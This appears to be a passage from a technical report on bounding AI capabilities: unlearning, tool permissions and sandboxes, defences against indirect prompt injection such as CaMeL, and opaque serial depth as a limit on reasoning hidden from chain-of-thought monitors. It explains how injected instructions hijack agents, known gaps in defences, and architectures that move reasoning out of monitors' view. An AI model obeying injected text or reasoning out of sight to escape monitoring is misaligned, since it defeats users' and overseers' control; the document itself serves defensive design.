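A developer could use this kind of trend to forecast the effect of filtering on a larger model, but Rathi and Radford warn that it might reverse. A sufficiently capable model could learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses, or from examples in its prompt. The amount of missed text also grows with the training set. If one token in 10,000 were unwanted text that the filter missed, a set of 550 billion tokens would contain 55 million such tokens, and one of 36 trillion, the size used for Qwen3, would contain 3.6 billion.

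When the researchers even slightly increased the errors in the classifier's labels, filtering became much less effective. Stricter filtering could compensate in larger models, though it somewhat weakened their other abilities. A deeper problem is that the classifier detects text about medicine, while the designer wants to remove any text that makes a model good at medicine, some of which may not mention medicine.

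*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method that is less affected by labelling errors than data filtering is. It directs what the model learns from text labelled as unwanted into a set of weights that the developer later removes. Unwanted text that nobody had labelled also changed mostly those weights, so removing them erased some of what the model had learned from text a filter would have missed.

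### Removing knowledge from a finished model

Unlearning would be more convenient than filtering because developers could apply it to an existing model, but it holds up poorly against retraining. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites tests in which further training recovered over 88% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. A common explanation, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports for safety fine-tuning in general, is that such training suppresses a capability without removing it. If so, a low score after unlearning is closer to evidence of the model's propensity than to a bound on its capability.

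Two repairs look promising. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* traces the weakness to methods that mainly change the dominant patterns in a network's internal activity, because retraining easily reverses those changes. Its proposed method also changes minor patterns, and much more of that change survives retraining. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) instead uses the suppressed model as a teacher for a new network that starts from random weights, so the student has no hidden knowledge to recover unless the teacher's outputs convey it. According to Rathi and Radford's summary, such a student can match a model trained only on harmless data. O'Brien and colleagues note that those experiments covered only models of up to 500 million parameters and 500 steps of retraining.

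### Why skills are hard to separate

Ideally, a designer would keep the parts of a network that handle one skill and delete the rest. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) found two obstacles to this, using small networks and an artificial task based on parity (whether a set of bits contains an odd or even number of ones).

The first obstacle is that a narrow skill may depend on broader training. Researchers tested this with one harder task, finding the parity of 16 bits, and four simple tasks, each finding the parity of a different group of four of those bits. When they trained networks only on the harder task, none of 40 learned it within two billion examples. When they included the simple tasks, 27 of 40 did, usually within 200 million. They explain that the network first learns the four small parities and then has to combine only four results.

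Removing an unwanted subject from the training data might also remove the groundwork for a wanted one. This effect could also help a designer, because a model without the groundwork for a forbidden skill might not learn it even if some examples remain in the data. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived, and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad body of text.

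The second obstacle is that networks spread a skill over many parts, which also serve other skills. After the researchers pruned a network as far as they could while keeping one task, a little training often recovered some of the task they had meant to remove. An extra stage of training that penalised the network for using many neurons separated the tasks in these small networks.

One experiment pruned the language model Llama-3.2-1B to specialise it in Python code, then trained it further to repair the damage. Deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least relevant to Python, so there was no sign of a separate set of "Python neurons". Pruning still needed less data than distillation or training from scratch to reach a given loss on Python. But the experiment didn't measure what else the pruned model could do, so the result helps forecast its performance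 on Python but doesn't put a limit on its other capabilities.

### A procedure for a designer

Suppose a publisher wants a biology tutor that cannot answer medical questions. The evidence suggests the following procedure:

1. Choose the domain and the narrowest workable format. The tutor has to read and write ordinary text, so its format gives little protection.
2. List the knowledge that the forbidden task needs, including its groundwork, and compare it with what the permitted task needs. Anatomy will probably be on both lists. If the publisher keeps it, the bound cannot cover questions that anatomy alone is enough to answer.
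3. Remove the listed material before training, and search what remains for leaks. Levine and colleagues filtered their training text by date, but their model still knew about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Small filtered and unfiltered models can give an early estimate of the slowdown.
4. Test for relearning. Fine-tune the finished model on medical text and record how much it takes to reach a stated score. Repeat the test with harmless text, with examples in the prompt, and with the relevant documents supplied.
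5. State the bound together with the conditions under which it lapses.

The publisher might claim (the figures here are invented), "Without outside documents, and after at most 300 million tokens of further training, the tutor will answer no more than 30% of these four-option medical questions correctly." This claim is weaker than the invoice clerk's cap because the 30% comes from tests. It no longer holds if anyone can retrain the weights beyond the tested amount, which the publisher cannot prevent after releasing them. It also no longer holds if anyone can give the tutor medical documents, through a search tool or by pasting a page into the chat.

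## Restricting what a system can act on: tools and permissions

Unlike the biology tutor's limit, a limit on tools doesn't depend on what the model knows. A model can change a file or a bank balance only through functions written in ordinary code. If the scaffold offers three functions, a designer can read them and list everything they do. Nobody can make a comparable list for a model's billions of weights, which is why tools are the easiest part of an AI system to restrict predictably.

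Software can compile some of this list. *AgentSecGraph*, a program described in *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026), examines an agent's source code without running it. It records the external effects the agent can cause, the checks that guard them and the privileges available. It doesn't block anything, so the designer still needs controls to enforce the list.

### What each control can prove

Least privilege is the old rule of computer security that each program should get only the permissions its job requires. The invoice clerk needs to file payment requests, so the bank can issue it a credential that allows only that. The designer can then prove that the clerk cannot approve its own requests or read the payroll, because the bank's server would refuse those actions whatever the model wrote. The rule is harder to apply to a general assistant. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points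 out that agents, unlike traditional programs, have no fixed task, which makes it hard to know what permissions they need. Someone also has to translate a policy from plain language into formal rules, and there is no reliable method for that.

An allow-list specifies the permitted actions, and all others are blocked. If the clerk's list contains 40 suppliers, the designer can prove that the clerk cannot request a payment to anyone else. Blocking known fraudsters instead would give a much weaker guarantee, since a new fraudster wouldn't be on the list.

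A typed interface restricts the form of each request. Suppose the scaffold accepts only a supplier number from 1 to 40 and a whole number of cents from 1 to 50,000. That allows 40 × 50,000 = 2,000,000 possible requests, few enough for software to check a rule against every one. The interface also limits how much information the clerk can leak. Choosing one of two million requests conveys log₂(2,000,000), or about 21 bits, so 20 requests a day convey at most about 420 bits, ignoring their timing. Adding a 140-character comment field, with 64 options for each character, would add 140 × 6 = 840 bits to every request, enough for a short message to the supplier.

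A sandbox is an isolated environment for running programs. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that can run each tool in a temporary container with no network access, read-only files, an unprivileged account and a time limit. Only structured messages pass in and out. The designer can then state that code inside the container cannot contact another computer, as long as the container software and operating system have no exploitable flaw.

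Limits on rate and spending cap the total effect, but the size of the cap depends on how the code counts requests. If the clerk's daily limit resets at midnight, it can file 20 requests at 23:59 and 20 more at 00:01, or €20,000 in two minutes. Counting requests over any 24-hour period prevents this. Several copies of the clerk also need a shared counter, because k copies with separate counters could request k × €10,000 a day.

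*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes an agent that combines most of these controls to diagnose overheating batteries in a fleet of vehicles. The agent may read sensor data and run simulations, but it can send vehicles only reversible, capped commands, such as a reduction in power. Software outside the model checks each command's format and preconditions and tries it in simulation. If a check fails, the software sends nothing to the vehicle and alerts a person. The designer can therefore list the worst commands that could reach a vehicle.

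These proofs all assume that the agent cannot bypass the controls. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) prevents this by giving one trusted program, the executor, sole access to functions with external effects. The agent proposes an action, and a policy engine must approve that exact request. Before acting, the executor recomputes a cryptographic fingerprint of the request and compares it with the approved one. If the agent has changed the recipient since approval, the fingerprints differ and the executor refuses. This guarantee holds even if an attacker completely controls the model and the code that runs it. However, the policy may be too broad and approve unwise requests.

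### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

Permissions that cover each action separately are not enough for an assistant that reads other people's messages. An assistant that is allowed to read and send email could forward private messages to a stranger without exceeding its permissions. An attacker can try to make it do this by hiding instructions in text it will read, a technique called indirect prompt injection. This can work because a language model receives its instructions and its data in the same stream of text.

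Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues designed CaMeL to prevent this, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a user asks an assistant to email Dana the total from the latest Acme invoice. Under the design, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe it, the assistant would proceed as follows:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short Python program that finds the invoice, extracts the total and emails it to Dana. This model never sees the invoice.
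2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the invoice and stores it in a variable.
3. The interpreter passes the invoice to a quarantined model, which has no tools. That model returns the total, and the interpreter stores it in another variable.
4. The interpreter keeps a label on each value that records where it came from and who may receive it. The total inherits the invoice's label. (Security researchers call these labels "capabilities", a different sense of the word from what a system can do.)
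5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. If Dana may not see the invoice, the interpreter blocks the email.

An instruction hidden in the invoice might fool the quarantined model, but that model has no tools, and the program has no step for carrying out the instruction.

This design guarantees control-flow integrity, which means the agent's tool calls can only follow a program that depends on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can still select between branches already in the program, such as "if the total exceeds €1,000, notify the manager as well". It can also supply false values, so if the invoice is forged, Dana will receive the wrong total. Where a false value would do serious damage, the designer needs a policy against it, such as requiring a payee's account number to come from the user.

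Girrens and Wang reduce such policies to one rule. Each value x has a confidentiality level C(x) and an integrity level I(x), which expresses how far its source is trusted. A value s may flow to a destination d only if

C(s) ≤ C(d) and I(d) ≤ I(s)

Private data cannot go to a public destination, and untrusted data cannot influence an action that requires trusted input. When a step combines several values, the result takes the highest confidentiality level and the lowest integrity level among them, so a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted. Plans in SPA use a small language without arithmetic or user-defined functions, so software can check all the data flows before any tool runs.

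### What the protection costs

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks involving office software, Slack, banking and travel. Testers attack the agent by planting hostile instructions in the data it reads. In Ma and Schmid's tests, an unprotected agent using gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, completed 70% of the ordinary tasks, and 31% of the attacks succeeded. With SecureClaw, those figures were 61% and 0.6%. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL was much more secure in earlier AgentDojo tests than simpler defences, such as marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request after it, and lost comparatively little usefulness.

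CaMeL tends to reduce task success less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

Most of the failures occurred because the privileged model had to write its program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that opens a file and learns that it needs another can fetch it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program allowed for it. In some runs, a sub-agent that couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates returned data for a similar machine or similar dates instead, and the program continued with that data. For similar reasons, *Twin Agent* (2026) considers planning everything in advance less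 suitable for long tasks such as software engineering, where an agent must repeatedly inspect results and change its approach.

Microsoft researchers have defined which tasks cause this difficulty. In the terms of Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, let S(d) be the set of action sequences that solve a task when the stored data is d. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works for every possible d:

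⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d

An agent that never inspects the results of its tools can solve only data-independent tasks, meaning those where the right actions don't depend on what the tools return. It can send Dana the latest invoice, because it can pass the file along unopened, but it can't complete today's items on a to-do list, because it would have to read the list to know what to do.

FIDES lets the planning model inspect untrusted data but then restricts what the agent may do next. To avoid these restrictions, it hides data in variables where possible and uses a quarantined model to extract short answers in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer passes on only one bit, even if the document is malicious. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark. With policies enforced, it also completed 16% more tasks than a basic agent when using OpenAI's o1 model.

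Designs from 2026 still face this trade-off. SPA fixes its plan in advance, as CaMeL does, and also keeps results for later requests. Turning on its flow checks reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 0.4% to zero, but also reduced success on ordinary tasks from 53% to 29%. Girrens and Wang used a small planning model, so a stronger one might do better, but the model was not the main cause of the drop. About 53% of runs ended because the plan failed a check, typically because it passed untrusted data to an action that required trusted input. Many legitimate tasks do this, such as paying the amount printed on a supplier's invoice. The checks stopped few additional attacks in the test because fixing the plan had already stopped most of them, but without the checks the designer could not prove that a false account number would never reach the payment tool.

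Asking a person about doubtful cases can recover some usefulness. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) tested agents that request approval only when a tool call fails a policy check. Tracking data flow reduced the number of approvals without reducing the number of tasks completed. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes RANDORI, an agent that lets its planning model approve certain uses of untrusted data in advance, so the resulting bound depends partly on that model's judgement.

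### When agents instruct other agents

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved this for hierarchies in which one agent calls others as tools. Under mild assumptions about what users can ask, if any tool returns untrusted data, the whole system lacks control-flow integrity even when each agent has it individually. An agent treats a message from the agent above it as a trusted instruction, but that message may contain text from an untrusted document.

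The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, the additional restriction lowered scores by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

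GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any protection, so these tests alone could not show whether attacks failed because of the system's design or because the model behaved well. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this result as evidence of general resistance, because attackers in a large public competition succeeded against every leading model tested. The argument for multi-CaMeL doesn't depend on which attacks were tested, but it does depend on the interpreter working correctly, and the interpreter has a known flaw. Suppose a program sets x to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an untrusted document contains a certain word. If the word is absent, x remains "no" and can keep its trusted label, even though its value depends on the document. The proof therefore applies to the protocol, which the current software may not fully enforce.

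### Tools whose effects nobody can list

The number of tools an agent has is a poor measure of what it can do. Khoo and colleagues note that a single connection to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, can let an agent take many different actions. The table below ranks common tools roughly by how much they expand what an agent can act on directly.

| Tool | What the agent can affect directly | What the designer can still bound |
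|---|---|---|
| None | Only what appears on a reader's screen | Which stored data the text may contain |
| Calculator or fixed database query | Nothing outside the conversation | Every possible query |
| Payment form with typed fields | One kind of transaction | Recipients, amounts and totals |
| Email to approved addresses | What the recipients read | Who receives messages and how many |
| Code interpreter without a network | Files and computation inside the sandbox | Running time, memory and outside contact |
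| Web browser | Anything that websites let a visitor do | Mainly which sites it visits and how often |
| Code interpreter with open internet access | Almost anything a remote programmer could do | Little beyond running time and spending |

A code interpreter is hard to bound because its input can be any program. It may be a single entry in the scaffold, but it lets the agent write functions the designer never considered. A web browser is similarly hard to bound because every site offers its own functions and can change them at any time. Some combinations of tools also allow actions that none of them allows alone.

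Even an agent that only reads the web can affect it. Costa and colleagues note that a search of the public web may have publicly observable effects, such as changing a site's visitor statistics. The address of a requested page can also carry private data to the site's owner. To avoid these risks, a designer can download the pages beforehand and give the agent a search tool that works only on the stored copies. The designer can then list the agent's possible effects again, but the agent's information will be out of date.

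### Effects through people, and knowledge that remains

A system without tools still affects the world through the people who read its output. If the invoice clerk has no payment tool and instead recommends payments to an accountant, the designer can prove that no payment happens without the accountant's approval. This guarantee offers little protection if the accountant receives 200 recommendations a day and approves them unread. Costa and colleagues warn that requests for confirmation can cause fatigue, and that attackers can manipulate the person who approves them.

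SPA treats the user's screen as another destination with its own policy and replaces any item that policy forbids with a marker. This can keep a confidential figure out of a reply, but it cannot limit what readers do with the rest of the text.

Restricting a model's tools does not change what it knows. A model that can explain how to forge an invoice can still explain it after losing access to the bank. Anyone who copies its weights into a different scaffold can give it new tools and use all of its skills. A bound based on restricting tools therefore applies to one deployment, and the designer has to say so. Preventing a model from explaining a dangerous subject requires restricting what it learns or what it may write.

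### Enforcement

All of these bounds depend on people writing and configuring software correctly. Ma and Schmid's guarantees hold only if every sensitive read and external action passes through trusted components and someone has correctly identified the data that needs protection. An attacker who takes over the executor can bypass these protections. Girrens and Wang similarly trust whoever sets the policies, and an incorrect policy can permit an unsafe action or block a safe one.

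Limits on a system's tools are only as reliable as their enforcement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It also reports that a July incident had shown that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

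Someone assessing a claim such as "this model has no internet access" should ask for evidence that the sandbox blocks connections, as well as a list of the model's tools. Testers can try to open connections from inside the sandbox, using the strongest model available and expert help. The operator should also be able to say which logs would reveal a connection, who watches them and how quickly that person could stop the system. If stopping it would take an hour, the spending and rate limits must be low enough to make an hour of unrestricted access tolerable, and they must be enforced on a machine that the agent cannot reach.

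## Bounding how much a system can compute between readable steps

Restricting a system's tools limits what it can do to the outside world, but not how much it can work out before anyone sees its reasoning. In most current language models, the architecture limits this too, by capping how many calculations the model can do in sequence before it produces a token. Long reasoning therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, where people or monitoring software can read it. An engineer can calculate the cap from the architecture before training begins.

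### Why a forward pass is shallow

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which keep a long list of numbers for each token in their input. Each layer updates all the lists in parallel, computing each token's new list from the previous layer's results for that token and the tokens before it. A model with 60 layers therefore makes 60 rounds of updates whether the prompt has ten tokens or 100,000, though a longer prompt adds parallel work to each round.

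The software stores these internal results so that later forward passes can use them, but this doesn't remove the limit. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains that a result from one layer is available only to higher layers in later passes. The model's work can return to the bottom layer only as a written token.

Suppose a prompt lists 1,000 swaps of five cups and asks for their final order. A person would update the order after each swap, which takes 1,000 steps in sequence. A 60-layer transformer that must answer immediately has only 60 rounds of computation, one per layer, so it needs a more parallel method.

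Computer scientists study such limits with circuits. A circuit consists of simple operations, called gates, connected without loops, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that circuits whose depth stays constant as the input grows can reproduce a transformer's forward pass, provided the transformer stores its numbers with limited precision. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a reasonable number of gates. If widely believed conjectures about this class are true, no choice of weights would let a single forward pass solve every system of linear equations, or track the cups through a list of any length.

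These results apply to exact solutions on sufficiently large inputs, which may be longer than anything a user would type. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated how large an input a fixed number of layers can handle. A transformer can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then repeatedly combine the results in pairs, so doubling the list requires only a few more layers. With suitable weights, 32 layers are enough for problems like the cups with up to 107 items, and 80 layers are enough for up to 440,000. A designer therefore can't use the theorem to identify ordinary tasks that an 80-layer model will fail.

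### What writing out the steps adds

With a chain of thought, the model can write down the order of the cups after each swap. Each written order goes back in at the bottom layer, so the next forward pass starts where the last one finished, and the model can do a thousand short calculations instead of one long one.

The gain depends on the number of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, studied slightly idealised transformers and found that steps add little if their number grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. If it grows in proportion to the length itself, a transformer can solve the cups problem at any length. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on the number of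 steps, transformers can simulate any computer program, according to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a puzzle much like the cups, in which the answer is one of 60 arrangements of five objects. The researchers trained small transformers, most with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements. Models that wrote down the running result solved lists of every length. When the researchers erased that text before the final answer, accuracy fell to 1 in 60, the same as guessing. Models trained to answer immediately solved short lists but failed on longer ones, and those with more layers solved longer lists before failing.

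### Counting the operations

Counting layers is a crude way to measure depth, because one layer can do much more work in sequence than another. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count gates instead. Each gate may combine two numbers, for example by adding them, or apply a function to one number. For a network that computes the function f and has S parameters, they define

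Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (length of the longest path in C)

where C ranges over circuits that compute f with a number of gates polynomial in S. Without this size limit, an enormous lookup table could replace any long calculation. The opaque serial depth of a system is the greatest such depth between one point that people can read and the next. For an ordinary language model the readable points are the tokens, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass.

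The smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Adding n numbers in pairs takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up, so adding four numbers takes two.

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (1) and applies a simple function to the result (1), for a depth of 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1), adds the products (2) and applies the function (1), for a depth of 4.
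- The output unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds the products (2), for a depth of 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Doubling the width of both hidden layers would raise it only to 11, because each of the two sums would need one more round. A third hidden layer of four units would raise it to 13.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is probably intractable, but a designer only needs an upper bound on its depth, and any circuit that computes the same function gives one. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds by hand of 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. The team also published a program that produces bounds in seconds, though they are about 28% higher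 than the hand-calculated ones.

### A figure that developers can settle before training

Brown-Cohen and colleagues left the choice of which points count as readable partly to judgement. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, replaced that judgement with three conditions that a readable point must meet. Pretraining must have taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that point. Every symbol the model can output there must get its meaning from that training, apart from a few with a stated purpose, such as an end-of-text marker. And the developer must not have changed the model to treat those symbols as some other kind of data. All three conditions depend on the architecture and the training plan, so a developer can check them before training.

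For a standard transformer, their measure is approximately

depth ≈ L(4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the width (how many numbers the model keeps for each token), S is now the number of tokens in the context, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Each layer contains four sums whose length depends on the width and one that runs over the whole context, and the 17 covers the remaining operations.

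A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 5,160. The base-2 logarithms of the width and context are 13 and 17, so each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86, and 60 × 86 = 5,160. Doubling the context would add only 60 to the depth, and doubling the width would add 240. Running all the layers twice before each token would double the depth to 10,320. If the model instead reasoned for 1,000 steps by passing its internal state back to itself without writing anything, the depth would be 5,160,000.

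These figures are not comparable with those of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, because Sheffield and colleagues let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit values, so one gate can replace several simpler ones. By their count, the smallest Gemma 3 model has a depth of 1,954 instead of 4,490. A claim about depth therefore has to state its counting rule.

Sheffield and colleagues also use the formula to forecast depth, which in open models has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. They expect depth to grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years, if training computation keeps growing fivefold a year and developers divide it between parameters and data as before. They found no open model that writes out a chain of thought and has a depth above 17,000.

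Two recent models don't fit the pattern. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeats a small normalising calculation so many times that it adds 12,200 to the count. Each repetition handles only 16 numbers and has no trained weights, so hardly any reasoning could be hidden there, and Sheffield and colleagues regard the high figure as a flaw in their measure. Kimi-K3's extra depth comes from a different form of attention, the operation that combines information across tokens. The researchers consider this increase somewhat concerning, though less so than the same increase from added layers.

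### How other designs compare

The table compares the main designs. "One pass" means the depth of a single forward pass, or 5,160 in the example above.

| Design | What passes between steps | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Written tokens | One pass |
| Looped transformer | Internal state, from one loop to the next | One pass × number of loops |
| Recurrent network | Internal state, from each token to the next | Grows with the length of the text |
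| Latent reasoning | Internal state in place of written reasoning | One pass × number of hidden steps |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | Written tokens and internal state | One pass × number of tokens written |
| Text diffusion | Draft tokens, sometimes with extra vectors | About one pass, or one pass × number of drafts |
| Stored internal states as memory | Internal state, from one session to the next | No limit from the architecture |

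Mixture-of-experts models divide parts of each layer into many small networks and use only a few of them for each token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested that this probably reduces depth. Their program gave 4,096 for an example with 11 billion parameters in use per token, compared with 11,268 for the dense 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The first figure assumes a context of only 512 tokens, but by their formula, using the same context for Gemma 3 would lower its figure by only about 130. For the newer Gemma 4 models, however, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher bound for a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters (21,235) than for a dense one with 31 billion (13,750). A designer should therefore calculate each model's depth and not assume that experts make it shallower.

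In a recurrent network, the state for each token depends on the state for the previous one, so the longest path runs through the whole text. Some designs that look recurrent are shallower. Mamba, for example, updates a hidden state token by token, but a mathematically equivalent calculation gets the same result mostly in parallel. Depth is a property of the function rather than the code that runs it, so Sheffield and colleagues count Mamba as only moderately deeper than a transformer.

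Looped transformers run some or all of their layers several times before producing a token. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) says their appeal is that they gain depth without more parameters. It also describes chain of thought as a kind of loop that produces a token on every round. In a latent-reasoning model such as Meta's COCONUT, the final internal state goes straight back to the first layer, so a reader sees nothing until the model has finished.

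The full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues writes normal text but also sends its top layer's internal state back to the bottom layer with each token. It performs about as many calculations in sequence as an ordinary model writing the same text. But it doesn't have to put its intermediate results into words, because an unreadable path runs alongside the text from the first token to the last. By the formula, the example model would have an opaque serial depth of about 5 million after 1,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues trained versions with 1 billion parameters that matched or approached ordinary models trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens, and the feedback added less than 1% to the computation per token. Some of their models also wrote shorter reasoning, which would be expected if part of the reasoning had moved out of the text.

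The bound for a text diffusion model depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, from Google DeepMind, starts with a block of random tokens and revises all of them in up to 48 rounds. Between rounds it passes on the draft tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends the tokens it assigns high probability. If these vectors count as unreadable, the bound is 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of the ordinary Gemma 4 model it is based on. Counting them as readable lowers the bound to 23,571, or 1.1 times that of Gemma 4.

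To test whether people could read the vectors, Engels and colleagues cut each one down to the tokens with a probability above 3%, and benchmark scores didn't fall. Even in the first rounds, more than 85% of the remaining tokens matched or resembled the final text at or near that position, so the vectors mostly held guesses about what the model would write. This supports the lower figure, but there were exceptions. In one number puzzle, the model wrote a 3, used it to calculate later terms, and then replaced it with the word "Gold" as instructed, so the 3 was missing from the final text. Sheffield and colleagues classify DiffusionGemma as deep because its vectors don't meet their conditions. The two groups' figures for the same model therefore differ by a factor of about 26.

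When agents exchange text or save their notes as text, the depth of computation between readable steps doesn't exceed that of one pass. If they exchange internal states, the depth grows with the longest chain of exchanges. A designer who connects several models therefore has to check the connections as well as the models.

### The case of GPT-6 Astra

Opaque serial depth became a public issue shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The technology publication The Information reported that part of the model was a looped transformer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI appeared to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*). Others worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since competitors might adopt looping and take it further.

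Pachocki replied that OpenAI had worked to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring since its first reasoning models. He also said that the computational depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Others argued that looping mattered less than total depth. A model that runs 30 layers twice has about the same serial depth as one that runs 60 layers once, and no obvious extra capacity for hidden reasoning.

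That argument is sound for two models of equal depth, but a factor of two still matters because it equals more than three years of scaling at the growth rate Sheffield and colleagues expect. They think it plausible that OpenAI's best models before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as the models it replaced. Outsiders can't turn Pachocki's comparison into a number because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's architecture. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies with secret architectures should report depth as a multiple of a publicly documented model's depth.

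Looping also makes depth easier to change. Adding layers to a finished model usually requires a lot of retraining, but an operator may be able to increase the number of loops by changing a setting. A bound for a looped model therefore has to specify the maximum number of loops and who can change it. For the example model, a developer could write, "With at most two loops and a context of 131,072 tokens, this model performs no more than 10,320 operations in sequence between readable tokens, by the rule of Sheffield and colleagues." The claim would no longer apply if anyone raised the limit on loops or gave the model a memory made of internal states.

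OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The cause is unclear. Kahn reports that Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, while Sheffield and colleagues think that greater depth could have contributed significantly.

### More steps, more capability

A bound on depth limits how much unseen reasoning a model can do in one step, so someone who reads every step knows that no long calculation took place between them. Developers can also check or reward each readable step separately. But the bound doesn't limit what the model can achieve over many steps. If the example model writes 12,000 tokens, it can perform about 62 million operations in sequence (12,000 × 5,160).

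Measured performance rises with the inference budget, the amount of computation a system may use when it runs. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a set of 907 mostly easy competition maths problems. It solved 45% when it had to answer immediately and 90.6% with a budget of 12,000 reasoning tokens.

He et al. erased the chains of thought that open reasoning models had already written. Accuracy on two sets of maths problems, MATH-500 and AIME, fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of a chain did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain, so the models depended on what the text contained. These drops may overstate the need for a chain, because a model trained to reason at length has had little practice answering without one.

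A token limit that is harmless on short problems can prevent success on longer ones, because the number of steps a task needs can grow with its length. In the experiment with arrangements of five objects, He and colleagues trained models to write chains of various fixed lengths, and only those that wrote one step for every item in the list solved the task. Splitting the same token budget across many separate attempts may not help, since *Let Me Think!* (2025) argues that one long chain can achieve as much as exponentially many short ones.

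A designer who wants to limit total computation therefore needs to cap tokens as well as bound depth. The scaffold has to count tokens across calls, because a model that runs out could save its notes and continue in a new session. Even then, these measures limit only the number of calculations done in sequence. To turn that into a limit on what the system can achieve, the designer would need to know how many calculations each task requires, which nobody knows for most practical tasks.

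### More skill at the same depth

The bound also doesn't determine how much a model can do in a single pass. Greenblatt tested this with arithmetic problems containing five to seven operations, such as (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)). Here // means division rounded down to a whole number. Each model had to give the answer immediately. The last column shows the results when the prompt contained the problem ten times.

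| Model | Problem given once | Problem given ten times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% |

Greater depth probably doesn't explain most of this improvement. The developers don't publish these models' depths, but if Sheffield and colleagues are right about OpenAI's models before Astra, GPT-5.2 was no deeper than GPT-4 and still scored more than twice as high. Training can teach a model to make better use of the same number of operations. Some researchers train models to do in one pass what used to take several written steps, which shortens the chain of thought without changing the depth.

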